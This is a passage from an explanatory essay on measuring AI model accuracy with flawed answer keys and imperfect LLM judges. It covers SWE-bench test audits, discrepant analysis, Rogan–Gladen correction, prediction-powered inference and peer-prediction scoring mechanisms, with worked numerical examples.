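| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The ranking on the full exam stayed the same, although GPT-5.2 narrowed Gemini's seven-point lead by about two points. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Gemini and Claude may have repeated more of the key's mistakes, or they may have better handled badly worded questions whose answers were right, but the published scores can't be used to tell which. Correcting the key for the word-sense test described earlier had a larger effect, moving GPT-5.5 ahead of the specialised system SANDWiCH.

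Experts can disagree about corrections too. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the pieces would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because computer chips round the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the old answer.

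In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors couldn't settle about two thirds to three quarters of the answers that had failed the first stage. Dropping every uncertain question therefore changes the mix of subjects in the test, so it is safer to publish the score both with and without those questions.

A reference can also be a program, such as the unit tests that SWE-bench uses to check whether a model has fixed a fault in a real software project. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the tests in the original version were often too specific, and some had nothing to do with the fault, so they could reject correct solutions. OpenAI created the Verified version partly to solve this problem, but it solved only some of it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set.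 At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set, had tests that reject working solutions.

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If models always failed the faulty tasks, no score could exceed about 84%, so the faulty tests may explain much of the apparent slowdown. A model could still pass some of these tasks by reproducing incidental details of the original fix, perhaps because it had seen the fix in training. Since the audit covered tasks that models often failed, it gives little evidence of how often broken code passes the tests.

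### Why re-checking disputed answers isn't enough

Having experts re-check only the questions where a model and the key disagree saves time, but it can make the score less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, model Y scored 93% although its real accuracy was 89%. Y disagrees with the key on 70 questions, and experts who re-check those will find that Y was right on 20. This raises Y's score to 95%, further from its real accuracy. The review can only raise the score, because the experts don't see the 60 questions where Y and the key give the same wrong answer.

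The same review raises model X's score from 90% to its true accuracy of 100%, so it ranks the two models correctly. But a tester who reviewed only Y's disputed answers, perhaps because Y's developer had complained, would make the comparison worse.

To correct Y's score, the experts also have to check some of the 930 answers that match the key. In a random sample of 200, they would find about 13 mistakes, or 6.5%. That rate implies about 60 shared errors among all 930, which brings the estimate back to 89%. A sample of this size gives a margin of error of about three points.

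Medical researchers call the flawed procedure discrepant analysis. Developers of DNA-based tests for chlamydia used it in the 1990s, and the statistician Alula Hadgu criticised it in *The Lancet* in 1996. The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests also advises against it and gives an example with 220 subjects. A laboratory that applied the definitive method only to the nine subjects on whom the tests disagreed would conclude that the new test was right for 219 subjects, or 99.5%. The correct figure was 212, because both tests were wrong about seven of the subjects on whom they agreed.

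The estimate of sensitivity is further off. The two tests agreed that 40 subjects had the condition, and the definitive method would add five whom only the new test had caught and one whom only the comparison test had caught. The new test would therefore appear to catch 45 of 46 cases, or 98%. Its true sensitivity is 86.3%, because both tests missed the same six people with the condition and gave the same healthy person a positive result.

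A sound audit of an answer key could work like this:

1. Collect every question on which at least one model's answer differs from the key.
2. Add a random sample of the questions on which every model matches the key.
3. Have at least two experts answer each question independently before they see any other answer. Then show them the candidate answers in random order, without saying which one comes from the key.
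4. Ask another expert to settle disagreements, and allow the verdict "cannot be determined".
5. Correct the key, regrade every model against it, and use the random sample to estimate how many mistakes remain.

Mixing the two groups of questions matters because experts may be more inclined to find fault with an answer they know is disputed. Pooling the models' disagreements also helps, because one model's disagreements can expose mistakes in the key that another model repeats. X differs from the key on all 100 of the key's mistakes, so reviewing those differences exposes the 60 mistakes that Y shares, and the corrected key gives Y its true score of 89%. This review misses only the mistakes that every model repeats, so the audit still needs the random sample. If 100 randomly chosen questions on which every model agrees with the key contain no mistakes, the error rate among such questions is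 unlikely to be above 3%.

### Correcting a pass rate for known error rates

Re-examining a whole key takes a lot of work, and it isn't possible when a judge model grades without one. Evaluators can instead measure how often the judge errs and correct the score for it. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula for this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

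For a judge, sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the model's true accuracy, then

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the right answers that the judge passes, and the second is the wrong answers that slip through. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

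Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The model's estimated accuracy is 0.50/0.65, or 76.9%. But if the judge is closely related to the model and shares more of its misconceptions, the judge's specificity on this model's answers might be only 0.50. The same pass rate would then imply an accuracy of 0.30/0.45, or 66.7%. A tester who used a specificity of 0.70 measured on another model would therefore overestimate this model's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

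The answer key acts as a judge that passes any answer matching it. It passes 870 of model Y's 890 right answers and 60 of Y's 110 wrong ones, so its sensitivity for Y is 0.978 and its specificity is 0.455. With these figures the formula returns exactly 89%, Y's true accuracy. With the figures for a model whose errors are independent of the key's (0.90 and 0.967), it returns the same impossible 103% as the independent-errors formula did earlier. Evaluators therefore have to measure error rates separately for each model, or at least compare them across models before reusing them.

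The formula also magnifies sampling error. Its denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Each percentage point of error in the pass rate becomes 1/J points in the estimate, or about 1.5 points when J is 0.65 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

Specificity is especially hard to estimate because strong models give few wrong answers. With 100 wrong answers, a measured specificity of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the estimate in the first example could lie between 73% and 80%. A random sample of 200 answers from a model that is 95% accurate would contain about ten wrong ones, and the margin would be nearly 0.3.

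### Judges that miss wrong answers

Low specificity seems to be common. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models each commented on the students' mistakes and judged whether one another's comments were valid. People labelled the comments from six of the models. Labelling the five that had no earlier annotations took about 200 hours of work.

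Most of the 14 judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. All of them missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments. Their overall accuracy hid this weakness because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that passed every comment would have been right 92.5% of the time, compared with about 91% for a judge that passed 96% of the valid comments and caught 25% of the invalid ones.

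Majority voting does little to correct a weakness that the judges share. A single judge's estimate of a model's share of valid comments was off by as much as 17.6 points. The worst error for a majority vote was 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired many verdicts that were missing or in the wrong format. Rejecting a comment when at least four of the 14 judges objected brought the worst error down to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold.

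Their most accurate method was a regression that extends the Rogan–Gladen idea to many models at once. It uses 196 pass rates, one for each pairing of a judge with a model, to estimate 42 unknowns. These are the 14 models' shares of valid comments and the 14 judges' sensitivities and specificities. The regression searches for the values that best reproduce the pass rates through the equation above, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show. It worked best when it penalised departures in specificity ten times as heavily as departures in sensitivity.

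With no human labels, the regression's worst error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one model, that error matched the four-vote rule's, and with labels for five, it fell to 1.2 points.

Calibration used five of the six labelled models and left only one to test, so 1.2 points is the average error on a single model, while 2.8 points is the four-vote rule's worst result across six. The models were also quite alike, and all but one had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments. Without using any judges, guessing that the sixth model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression improved on that guess, but a more varied group of models would have tested it better.

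The method also assumes that a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and the Rogan–Gladen example shows what can happen when it is false. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and offers a version that lets them differ between groups of outputs.

### Using a sample of the model's own answers

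Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids the assumption. Experts check a random sample of the answers from the model being scored, the judge grades those answers and all the rest, and the tester combines the results:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unchecked answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the checked answers

The second part measures how much the judge overrates this particular model, and the formula removes that amount from the score. This correction works whatever the reason for the judge's mistakes, as long as the checked answers are a random sample and the experts are right.

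Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 answers and passed 80% of them. Experts check 200 more and find 154 right. The judge passes 160 of those 200, of which 146 are right and 14 are wrong. The prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 80% + (77% − 80%) = 77%. The experts' sample alone also gives 77%, but PPI reduces the margin of error from about 6.0 points to about 4.7.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

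estimate = experts' pass rate on the checked answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unchecked answers − judge's pass rate on the checked answers)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. Here it is about 0.7, which reduces the margin of error to 4.4 points. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to zero, and the tester is left with the experts' sample, having lost little except the cost of running the judge. The Rogan–Gladen formula, by contrast, becomes more erratic as the judge gets worse.

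Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared these methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with a known key. The judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning was sound and led to the correct option. On the biology questions, with Mistral Large as judge, the results for two small models were as follows:

| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma's lead, in points |
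|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Some of the Gemma answers it rejected may have reached the right option through poor reasoning, which the judge was told to fail. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen made the mistake much larger, and the 95% confidence interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, excluded zero, so the wrong result looked reliable. Using each model's own error rates widened the interval to between −63.5 and +52.8, too wide to show which model was better, because J for Gemma was only about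 0.09.

PPI++ was the only method in the table to put Gemma ahead. It used the same total number of checked answers as the version with shared error rates, split between the two models. Its estimate was still about ten points too high, and its interval, from +5.9 to +23.7, just missed the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the experts' sample, and an unlucky sample could explain much of the error.

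The maths questions show that a problem can be hard to see in advance. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, and the difference in the judge's J between them was small enough to be due to chance. Yet the correction with shared error rates put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded a tie. PPI++ put Qwen 0.9 points ahead, with an interval that easily included a tie.

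Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. If J is low or clearly differs between models, the tester should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most appealing result. The tester also can't save work by using one model's checked answers in the PPI formula for another model. Fiedler shows that the estimate is then unbiased only if the weight is 1/J, which makes the method equivalent to Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates.

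### How much expert time a judge can save

PPI needs a fresh set of checked answers for every model, so it matters how small that set can be. Dorner and colleagues work out the limit under these assumptions: each answer is simply right or wrong, experts check a random sample, the tester wants an estimate with no systematic error, and the method doesn't model how the judge behaves on particular kinds of question. They prove that PPI with the best weight is then as precise as any method can be. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, each checked answer is worth at most

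1/(1 − ρ²)

checked answers without a judge, no matter how many verdicts the judge provides. In the example of 200 checked answers, ρ² is about 0.46, so the limit is about 1.85.

Their main result is that this factor can't exceed 2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of answers that need checking.

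Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on ten of the model's answers. At its most useful, the judge catches all ten wrong answers, so its ten mistakes are all right answers that it fails. It then passes 80 answers, all of them right, which leaves an expert nothing to correct among the passes. It fails the other 20, and each of those is as likely to be right as wrong.

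The variance that remains after seeing the verdicts is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 without a judge. Each checked answer is then as informative as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 answers checked without a judge. If the judge's ten mistakes include passing some wrong answers, this factor is smaller, because half of the answers it fails are still right and its passes are also unreliable. In general, the factor for such a judge is at most twice the model's accuracy, a limit that approaches 2 as accuracy approaches 100%.

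To measure this model's accuracy to within two points, experts would have to check about 900 answers without a judge and at least 500 with one. That is a useful reduction, but experts still have to check hundreds of answers for every new model.

High agreement with the experts doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any work. A judge that passed all 100 answers would agree with the experts on 90 of them but save no work, because its verdicts never vary. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge may save nothing at any level of agreement that is at least 50% but below 100%, even if its average score is exactly right.

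Savings in practice are usually below the limit. On MMLU, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Dorner and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's plain verdict with the probability it gave to the model's answer, which helped. The factor then slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies they review, PPI rarely made a sample of checked answers worth more than 1.5 times its size.

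A tester can sometimes escape the limit by changing the assumptions behind it. The most promising case is a task where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because the judge can then be more reliable than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. A specialised judge with plenty of training data might achieve this, or a strong model judging a cheap one.

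A tester can also sample more cleverly by dividing the questions into groups, such as subjects, and applying PPI within each, but this has helped less. Experiments by Dorner and colleagues suggest that for leading models it rarely beats the same grouped sampling without a judge by more than a factor of two.

Sharing labels between models, as in the regression by Jain and colleagues, avoids the limit by assuming that the judge treats all models alike. This can save a lot of work when the assumption holds, but checking it requires labels for each model. A tester who expects to score many similar models might fully label several at the start, then spot-check each new one.

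Outside evidence is also needed when the judge compares pairs of answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that such comparisons contain no information about how much of a judge's preference is due to an answer's quality and how much to its presentation, such as its length. A statistical model can still produce a "debiased" ranking from them, but the split between quality and bias comes from an assumption the analyst made.

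A tester who only needs to know which of two models is more accurate, and by how much, needs fewer expert checks. Experts can check only the questions on which the two models differ, regardless of the key's answers, because when both models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, and the difference in accuracy is unaffected. Models X and Y differ on 110 of the 1,000 questions, and checking those 110 would establish that X leads by exactly 11 points. It wouldn't establish either model's accuracy, because the answers they share would remain unchecked.

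## Scoring without an answer key: peer prediction

All the audits and corrections above need someone who can establish the right answer to at least some of the questions. Peer prediction methods don't, because they reward respondents for the information their answers give about other respondents' answers. Economists and computer scientists designed these methods for people who review products, label images or grade classmates' essays, and researchers have since applied them to language models. The reward can be money, points or marks, as long as respondents want more of it.

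### Paying raters to match each other

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards two raters when they give the same answer to the same question. In the ESP game, for example, two players see the same picture and score points when both type the same word. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) reports that the game has labelled more than 100 million images.

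Output agreement works badly when a rater has seen something unusual. Suppose two raters check a type of claim that is true 10% of the time. Each rater's check gives a signal, "yes" or "no", that is right 80% of the time, and the raters' errors are independent.

A rater will see "yes" for 80% of the true claims (8% of all claims) and 20% of the false ones (18% of all claims). After a "yes" signal, the claim is therefore true with probability 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.308. The other rater, or peer, will also see "yes" with probability 0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2 ≈ 0.385. If the peer is honest, the rater wins the payment with probability 0.385 by saying "yes" and 0.615 by saying "no", so the rater does better by saying "no" despite having seen "yes".

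This rater also thinks the claim is probably false, but the person collecting the reports wants the rater's signal rather than that conclusion, because signals can be combined. Two independent "yes" signals raise the probability that the claim is true to 64%, and three raise it to 88%. If every rater who sees "yes" reports "no", the collector will never find the true claims.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition for output agreement to reward honesty on yes/no questions. Whichever signal a rater sees, the peer must be more likely to have seen the same signal than the other one. The paper calls this strong diagonalization. With raters who are 80% accurate, it holds only if between 20% and 80% of the claims are true.

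Waggoner and Chen studied what output agreement collects when the condition fails. They proved that it always has an equilibrium in which both players answer from their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing their answers if the other doesn't. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the species. In the example of the claims, the raters' only common knowledge is that such claims are usually false, so both say "no".

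Players can do even worse than that. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, a hidden shape is a star or a triangle, and there are three possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | Shape | What player 1 can tell | What player 2 can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | star | it is A | it is A or B |
| B | 0.35 | triangle | it is B or C | it is A or B |
| C | 0.25 | triangle | it is B or C | it is C |

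Each player has to name the likelier shape. An honest player 2 says "star" in situations A and B, because A is likelier than B. When player 1 knows that the situation is B or C, the shape must be a triangle, but there is a 58% chance that the situation is B and player 2 will say "star", so player 1 does best to say "star" too. Player 2 can work this out, and they end up always saying "star", even in situation C, where both know that the shape is a triangle.

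The result depends on the question. If the players estimate an average and lose points according to the squared distance between their answers, the same kind of reasoning leads them to the average implied by their common knowledge. But Waggoner and Chen also prove that, without verification or assumptions about what the players know, no method can guarantee anything better than common knowledge, at least with a strict incentive.

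### Turning the report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser make such an assumption in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, published in a journal in 2005), which lets them elicit honest reports. They had in mind sites like eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one. A reward for agreement would therefore discourage the first buyer from reporting the problem.

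In their method, a rater reports only the signal. The organiser, whom they call the center, uses that signal to forecast the peer's report and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the running example, the forecast probability that the peer will say "yes" is 0.385 after a "yes" report and 0.216 after a "no" report.

Suppose the rater has seen "yes" and the peer is honest. Under the logarithmic rule, the rater's expected scores are:

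- for saying "yes": 0.385 × ln 0.385 + 0.615 × ln 0.615 ≈ −0.666
- for saying "no": 0.385 × ln 0.216 + 0.615 × ln 0.784 ≈ −0.739

Honesty now scores higher, even though the peer will probably say "no". A rater who has seen "no" also scores higher by being honest (−0.522 against −0.587). The result is a truthful equilibrium, in which nobody gains by misreporting as long as everyone else is honest. The center does all the calculations, and the rater has to trust that they are correct.

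The center can do so only if it knows how common true claims are and how accurate the raters' checks are, and if the raters have the same beliefs. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these quantities from past ratings. Their method also requires different signals to imply different forecasts, as they nearly always do when they carry information about the same thing.

If a rater's beliefs differ from the center's, an honest report may no longer have the highest expected score. For example, a rater who thinks only 2% of such claims are true will, after seeing "yes", expect the peer to say "yes" with probability 0.245. That is much closer to the forecast for a "no" report (0.216) than to the one for a "yes" report (0.385), so saying "no" has the higher expected score, −0.560 against −0.601. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters also state their prior beliefs, preferably before they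 see the item.

The payments also have to cover the effort of checking. Against an honest peer, a rater who always says "no" without checking expects a score of −0.578, while one who checks and reports honestly expects −0.560. The difference is only 0.019 points, so if the effort of a check is worth ten cents, each point must be worth more than about $5.30. At that rate, the payment for a "no" report changes by about $6.80 depending on the peer's report. Checking and reporting honestly still earns more on average, but any single payment depends far more on luck than on whether the rater checked.

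A more serious problem is that honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If every rater always says "no", each scores ln 0.784 ≈ −0.244, much more than the honest average of −0.560. A rater who switched to "yes" would score only ln 0.615 ≈ −0.486, so nobody gains by being the first to switch. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports don't depend on the claims, and it saves the raters the effort of checking them.

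Waggoner and Chen prove that practically every method without verification has an uninformative equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a stronger result for two raters who answer a single yes/no question: if honesty is an equilibrium, the raters earn more in some uninformative equilibrium.

Miller and colleagues suggest several defenses against collusion. The center can charge each rater for another's payment, so that the payments add up to zero and the raters can't all gain at once. It can also choose each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, look for suspicious patterns, and have an outside expert evaluate the product. Random pairing doesn't prevent raters from agreeing to "always say no", because that plan works with any peer. Making the payments add up to zero removes the extra pay from colluding, but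 the raters would still save the effort of evaluating the product.

### Comparing answers to several questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, looked for a way to make people work hard when nobody can observe either the truth or their effort. Their solution is to ask each rater several similar yes/no questions. One question that both raters answered becomes the bonus question, and each rater earns a point if their answers to it match. The center then takes one rater's answer to a second question and the other's answer to a third, and deducts a point if those match. The raters don't know which questions will play which part. The expected payment is

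P(answers to the same question match) − P(answers to different questions match)

This is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, which is also the numerator of Cohen's kappa. Two honest raters in the running example agree on the same claim with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On different claims, they agree with probability 0.26² + 0.74² ≈ 0.615, because each says "yes" 26% of the time. Each rater's expected score is therefore about 0.065 points. If both always say "no", they always receive both the bonus and the penalty, so they score zero.

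The penalty also gives a rater with an unusual signal a reason to report it. After seeing "yes", a rater who says "yes" matches an honest peer with probability 0.385 if this is the bonus question and 0.26 if it is a penalty question. If the rater says "no" instead, the probabilities are 0.615 and 0.74. The expected score is therefore positive for saying "yes" and negative for saying "no".

The table compares the average payment under the three schemes for the running example:

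| What the raters do | Output agreement | Scored forecast | Bonus minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.68 | −0.560 | 0.065 |
| Both always say "no" | 1 | −0.244 | 0 |
| This rater always says "no", the peer is honest | 0.74 | −0.578 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they see | 0.68 | −0.901 | 0.065 |

"Always say no" is still an equilibrium in the last column, but it scores lower than honesty. Reporting the opposite of one's true answer scores the same as honesty. Shnayder and colleagues don't consider this a practical problem, because raters would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing.

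With more than two possible answers, the method can reward raters for failing to distinguish between some of them. Suppose two graders mark essays as poor, fair or good. When both are honest, they agree on "poor" for 15% of essays, on "fair" for 13% and on "good" for 32%. For 24%, one says "poor" and the other says "fair". For the remaining 16%, one says "good" and the other gives a lower grade. Each grader marks 30% of essays "poor", 30% "fair" and 40% "good".

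Honest graders match on 60% of essays and would match on 34% by chance, so each expects 0.26 points. If both say "poor" whenever they think an essay is poor or fair, they match on 84% and would match on 52% by chance, so each expects 0.32 points while giving less information.

Such patterns are common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 student assessments of one another's work on a large online course platform, covering 104 questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is sure to make honesty the highest-scoring strategy only if seeing one grade makes a peer less likely to give each of the other grades. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with four or five, because seeing one grade tends to make neighbouring grades more likely too.

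Their alternative, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance predicts. In the essay example, "poor" and "fair" count as a match, so honest graders get the 0.32 points without blurring their grades. Shnayder and colleagues prove that under this rule no strategy scores higher on average than honesty, and that any strategy that ignores the signals averages zero. If the center doesn't know which answers go together, it can learn this from the reports, given enough questions. It splits the questions in half and uses each half to set the scoring for the other, so raters can't influence the rule for their own answers.

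Even with this guarantee, some other strategies may score as high as honesty. A grader who says "poor" for every poor or fair essay still scores 0.32 points in the example, because the rule no longer distinguishes the two grades. Only about half of the 104 questions were free of this problem.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains why these methods work. It proposes paying each rater the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. Guessing, merging two answers or adding random errors all process the rater's signal, which can never increase the information it carries about the peer's. In the running example, two honest raters share 0.019 bits of information per claim, and two who always say "no" share none. With an unlimited number of questions, no strategy pays more than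 honesty, whatever the other raters do. A rater who reverses every answer still earns the same amount, and the paper proves that no truthful method can prevent this without knowing in advance how signals are distributed.

The same account explains the flaw in the scored forecast. When both raters are honest, its average payment is −0.560, which equals the mutual information (0.013 in natural-logarithm units) minus the unpredictability of the peer's reports (0.573). Raters who all say "no" lose the 0.013 but avoid most of the 0.573 penalty by making their reports predictable. Paying for mutual information alone removes that incentive.

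### When raters coordinate on a cheap signal

All these results assume that raters can base their answers only on the signal the center wants. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) object that real questions have many other features. A student grading an essay can see its length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance, and could score it on those instead of reading it.

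In the running example, suppose every rater says "yes" if the claim has an even number of words and "no" otherwise. Raters then always match on the same claim, and if half of the claims have an even number of words, they match half the time on different claims. Each rater earns 0.5 points under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, nearly eight times what honest checking earns, even though the reports are unrelated to whether the claims are true. The gap is even larger under mutual information, which is one bit for word-counting and 0.019 bits for honest checking.

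Gao and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the reports, without information about how the signals are distributed, has this weakness. The reports alone don't show which signal people used. If checking takes effort and another signal takes none, there are always some circumstances in which everyone would be better off using the effortless one.

Shnayder and colleagues reply that the manipulation fails if raters score higher by reporting the intended signal than by reporting any alternative. This requires honest answers to agree closely on each question and vary enough between questions. The condition is useful to check but hard to meet on yes/no questions. Even if half of the claims were true and each rater were 95% accurate, honest raters would score only about 0.41 points, still less than the word-counters.

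Raters also have to find a shared rule before they can use it, which is harder if they can't communicate. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues point out that one of the experiments with honest reports offered many possible answers, which would have made coordination harder.

Gao and colleagues favour spot-checking as an alternative. A trusted expert evaluates a random share of the items, and the raters' pay on those items depends on their agreement with the expert. They get a flat fee for all other items. Using peer prediction on the unchecked items can mean that the expert has to check more items.

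Suppose the expert is always right, and the effort of checking a claim is equivalent to losing 0.01 points for a rater. Under the same bonus-and-penalty rule, with the expert as the peer, a careful rater earns 0.108 points per spot-checked claim and a word-counter earns nothing. If raters get a flat fee for the claims that aren't spot-checked, careful work is worth the effort as long as the expert checks more than about 9% of claims.

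With peer prediction on the unchecked claims, word-counters earn 0.5 points on each, while careful raters earn 0.065. Careful work then pays the group more only if the expert checks at least 82% of claims. Multiplying all the payments by ten would lower the check rate needed with a flat fee to about 1%, but the rate needed with peer prediction only to 80%. Raters paid a flat fee gain nothing by coordinating, so the spot checks only have to make careful work worthwhile for each rater individually, whereas with peer prediction they have to outweigh the rewards of going along with the group.

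Gao and colleagues prove that the simpler scheme needs no more checks than the combined one for every peer-prediction method they knew of that doesn't require knowing the signals' distribution. The comparison assumes that raters will settle on whichever equilibrium pays them best, which may be too pessimistic about people who can't communicate. It also assumes that a trusted expert is available. When no expert can check the answers, as with a survey about private experiences, peer prediction may be the only way to give people a reason to answer carefully.

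### Whether payments measure quality

To score respondents, and not just motivate them, a scheme must give the better ones higher scores. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, call this measurement integrity. A scheme can be fair on average and still lack it because, as they point out, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B.

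In the running example, suppose one rater checks every claim and another always says "no", and each is paired with honest peers under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The careful rater would average 0.065 points per bonus question and the lazy one would average zero, but the score on a single question can be 1, 0 or −1. After 100 bonus questions, the careful rater would be ahead only about three times in four. Raising that to 95% would take about 550 bonus questions.

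Burrell and Schoenebeck tested several methods for grading the graders, where students mark one another's work and then receive a mark for how well they did it. They simulated a class in which each student graded four submissions per assignment. The simulated students differed in bias and effort, and the simulation supplied the true grades. They also used nearly 11,000 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

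They first assumed that all graders were honest and measured how well the payments separated accurate graders from inaccurate ones. They separately measured how much graders could gain by misreporting. They tested output agreement, Correlated Agreement and several related methods, and a version of agreement that pays more for matching on a rare answer. For comparison, they used a simple score, the squared distance between a student's grade and the average of all grades for that submission.

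Most of the peer-prediction methods measured quality poorly compared with the simple baselines. But the methods that measured quality best were easy to exploit. A method's theoretical guarantees only roughly predicted how well it resisted manipulation in the tests.

The best compromise came from adding a statistical model of grading, which estimates each student's bias and reliability, and using those estimates in the payment. This improved some of the methods on both counts. But the center again has to know a good deal about how the reports arise, a requirement that Correlated Agreement was meant to avoid.

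The real course data are weaker evidence than the simulation, because some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that combined instructors' and students' grades, which may have favored a score based on distance from the average. The simulation doesn't have this problem, and Burrell and Schoenebeck found the same main results in both. Peer grading is also a hard case, because a student may grade only three to six submissions for each of about ten assignments. With thousands of answers per respondent, much of the luck in the scores would average out.

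Comparing each report with many peers' reports also helps, and takes little extra work once the reports are collected. Miller and colleagues note that this removes the luck of being paired with a particular peer, but not the luck of drawing an unusual item.

### What a truthful report guarantees

In this literature, a "truthful" method is one that gives people a reason to report honestly what they have seen or believe, though their beliefs may still be false. If most raters share a mistake, they will report it honestly and be paid more than raters who don't make it.

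Suppose that half of a set of claims are true, a quarter are known to be false, and a quarter are misconceptions that all ordinary raters sincerely believe. These raters are right about 75% of the claims and always agree with each other. They say "yes" 75% of the time, so two raters judging different claims would give the same answer with probability 0.625. Each rater therefore earns 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 points per bonus question.

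An expert who is right about every claim agrees with an ordinary peer on 75% of them. When their answers to different claims are compared, they match half the time. The expert earns the difference, 0.25 points, which is a third less than people who are wrong about a quarter of the claims earn. Adding questions or peers wouldn't close this gap, because it isn't due to chance.

Answering honestly may still be the expert's best strategy. An expert who knows that a claim is false, but not whether it is a popular misconception, can't do better than to say "no". But an expert who can recognise the misconceptions could say "yes" to them and score the full 0.375 points. Such an expert has one signal about the truth and another about what other people think, and the score depends on the second.

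Miller and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. They suggest asking reviewers to report separately on everything that would help predict another reviewer's answers, such as the proposal's quality from each discipline's viewpoint. In Bayesian truth serum, respondents directly report their predictions of others' answers.

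## Asking respondents to predict what others will say

Under peer prediction, an expert who recognised popular misconceptions scored best by repeating them, because knowing other people's views could raise the expert's score only if the expert answered as they would. Asking respondents separately to predict what others will say removes that incentive. Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a method for doing this in *Science* in 2004 and called it Bayesian truth serum.

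### How the truth serum scores an answer

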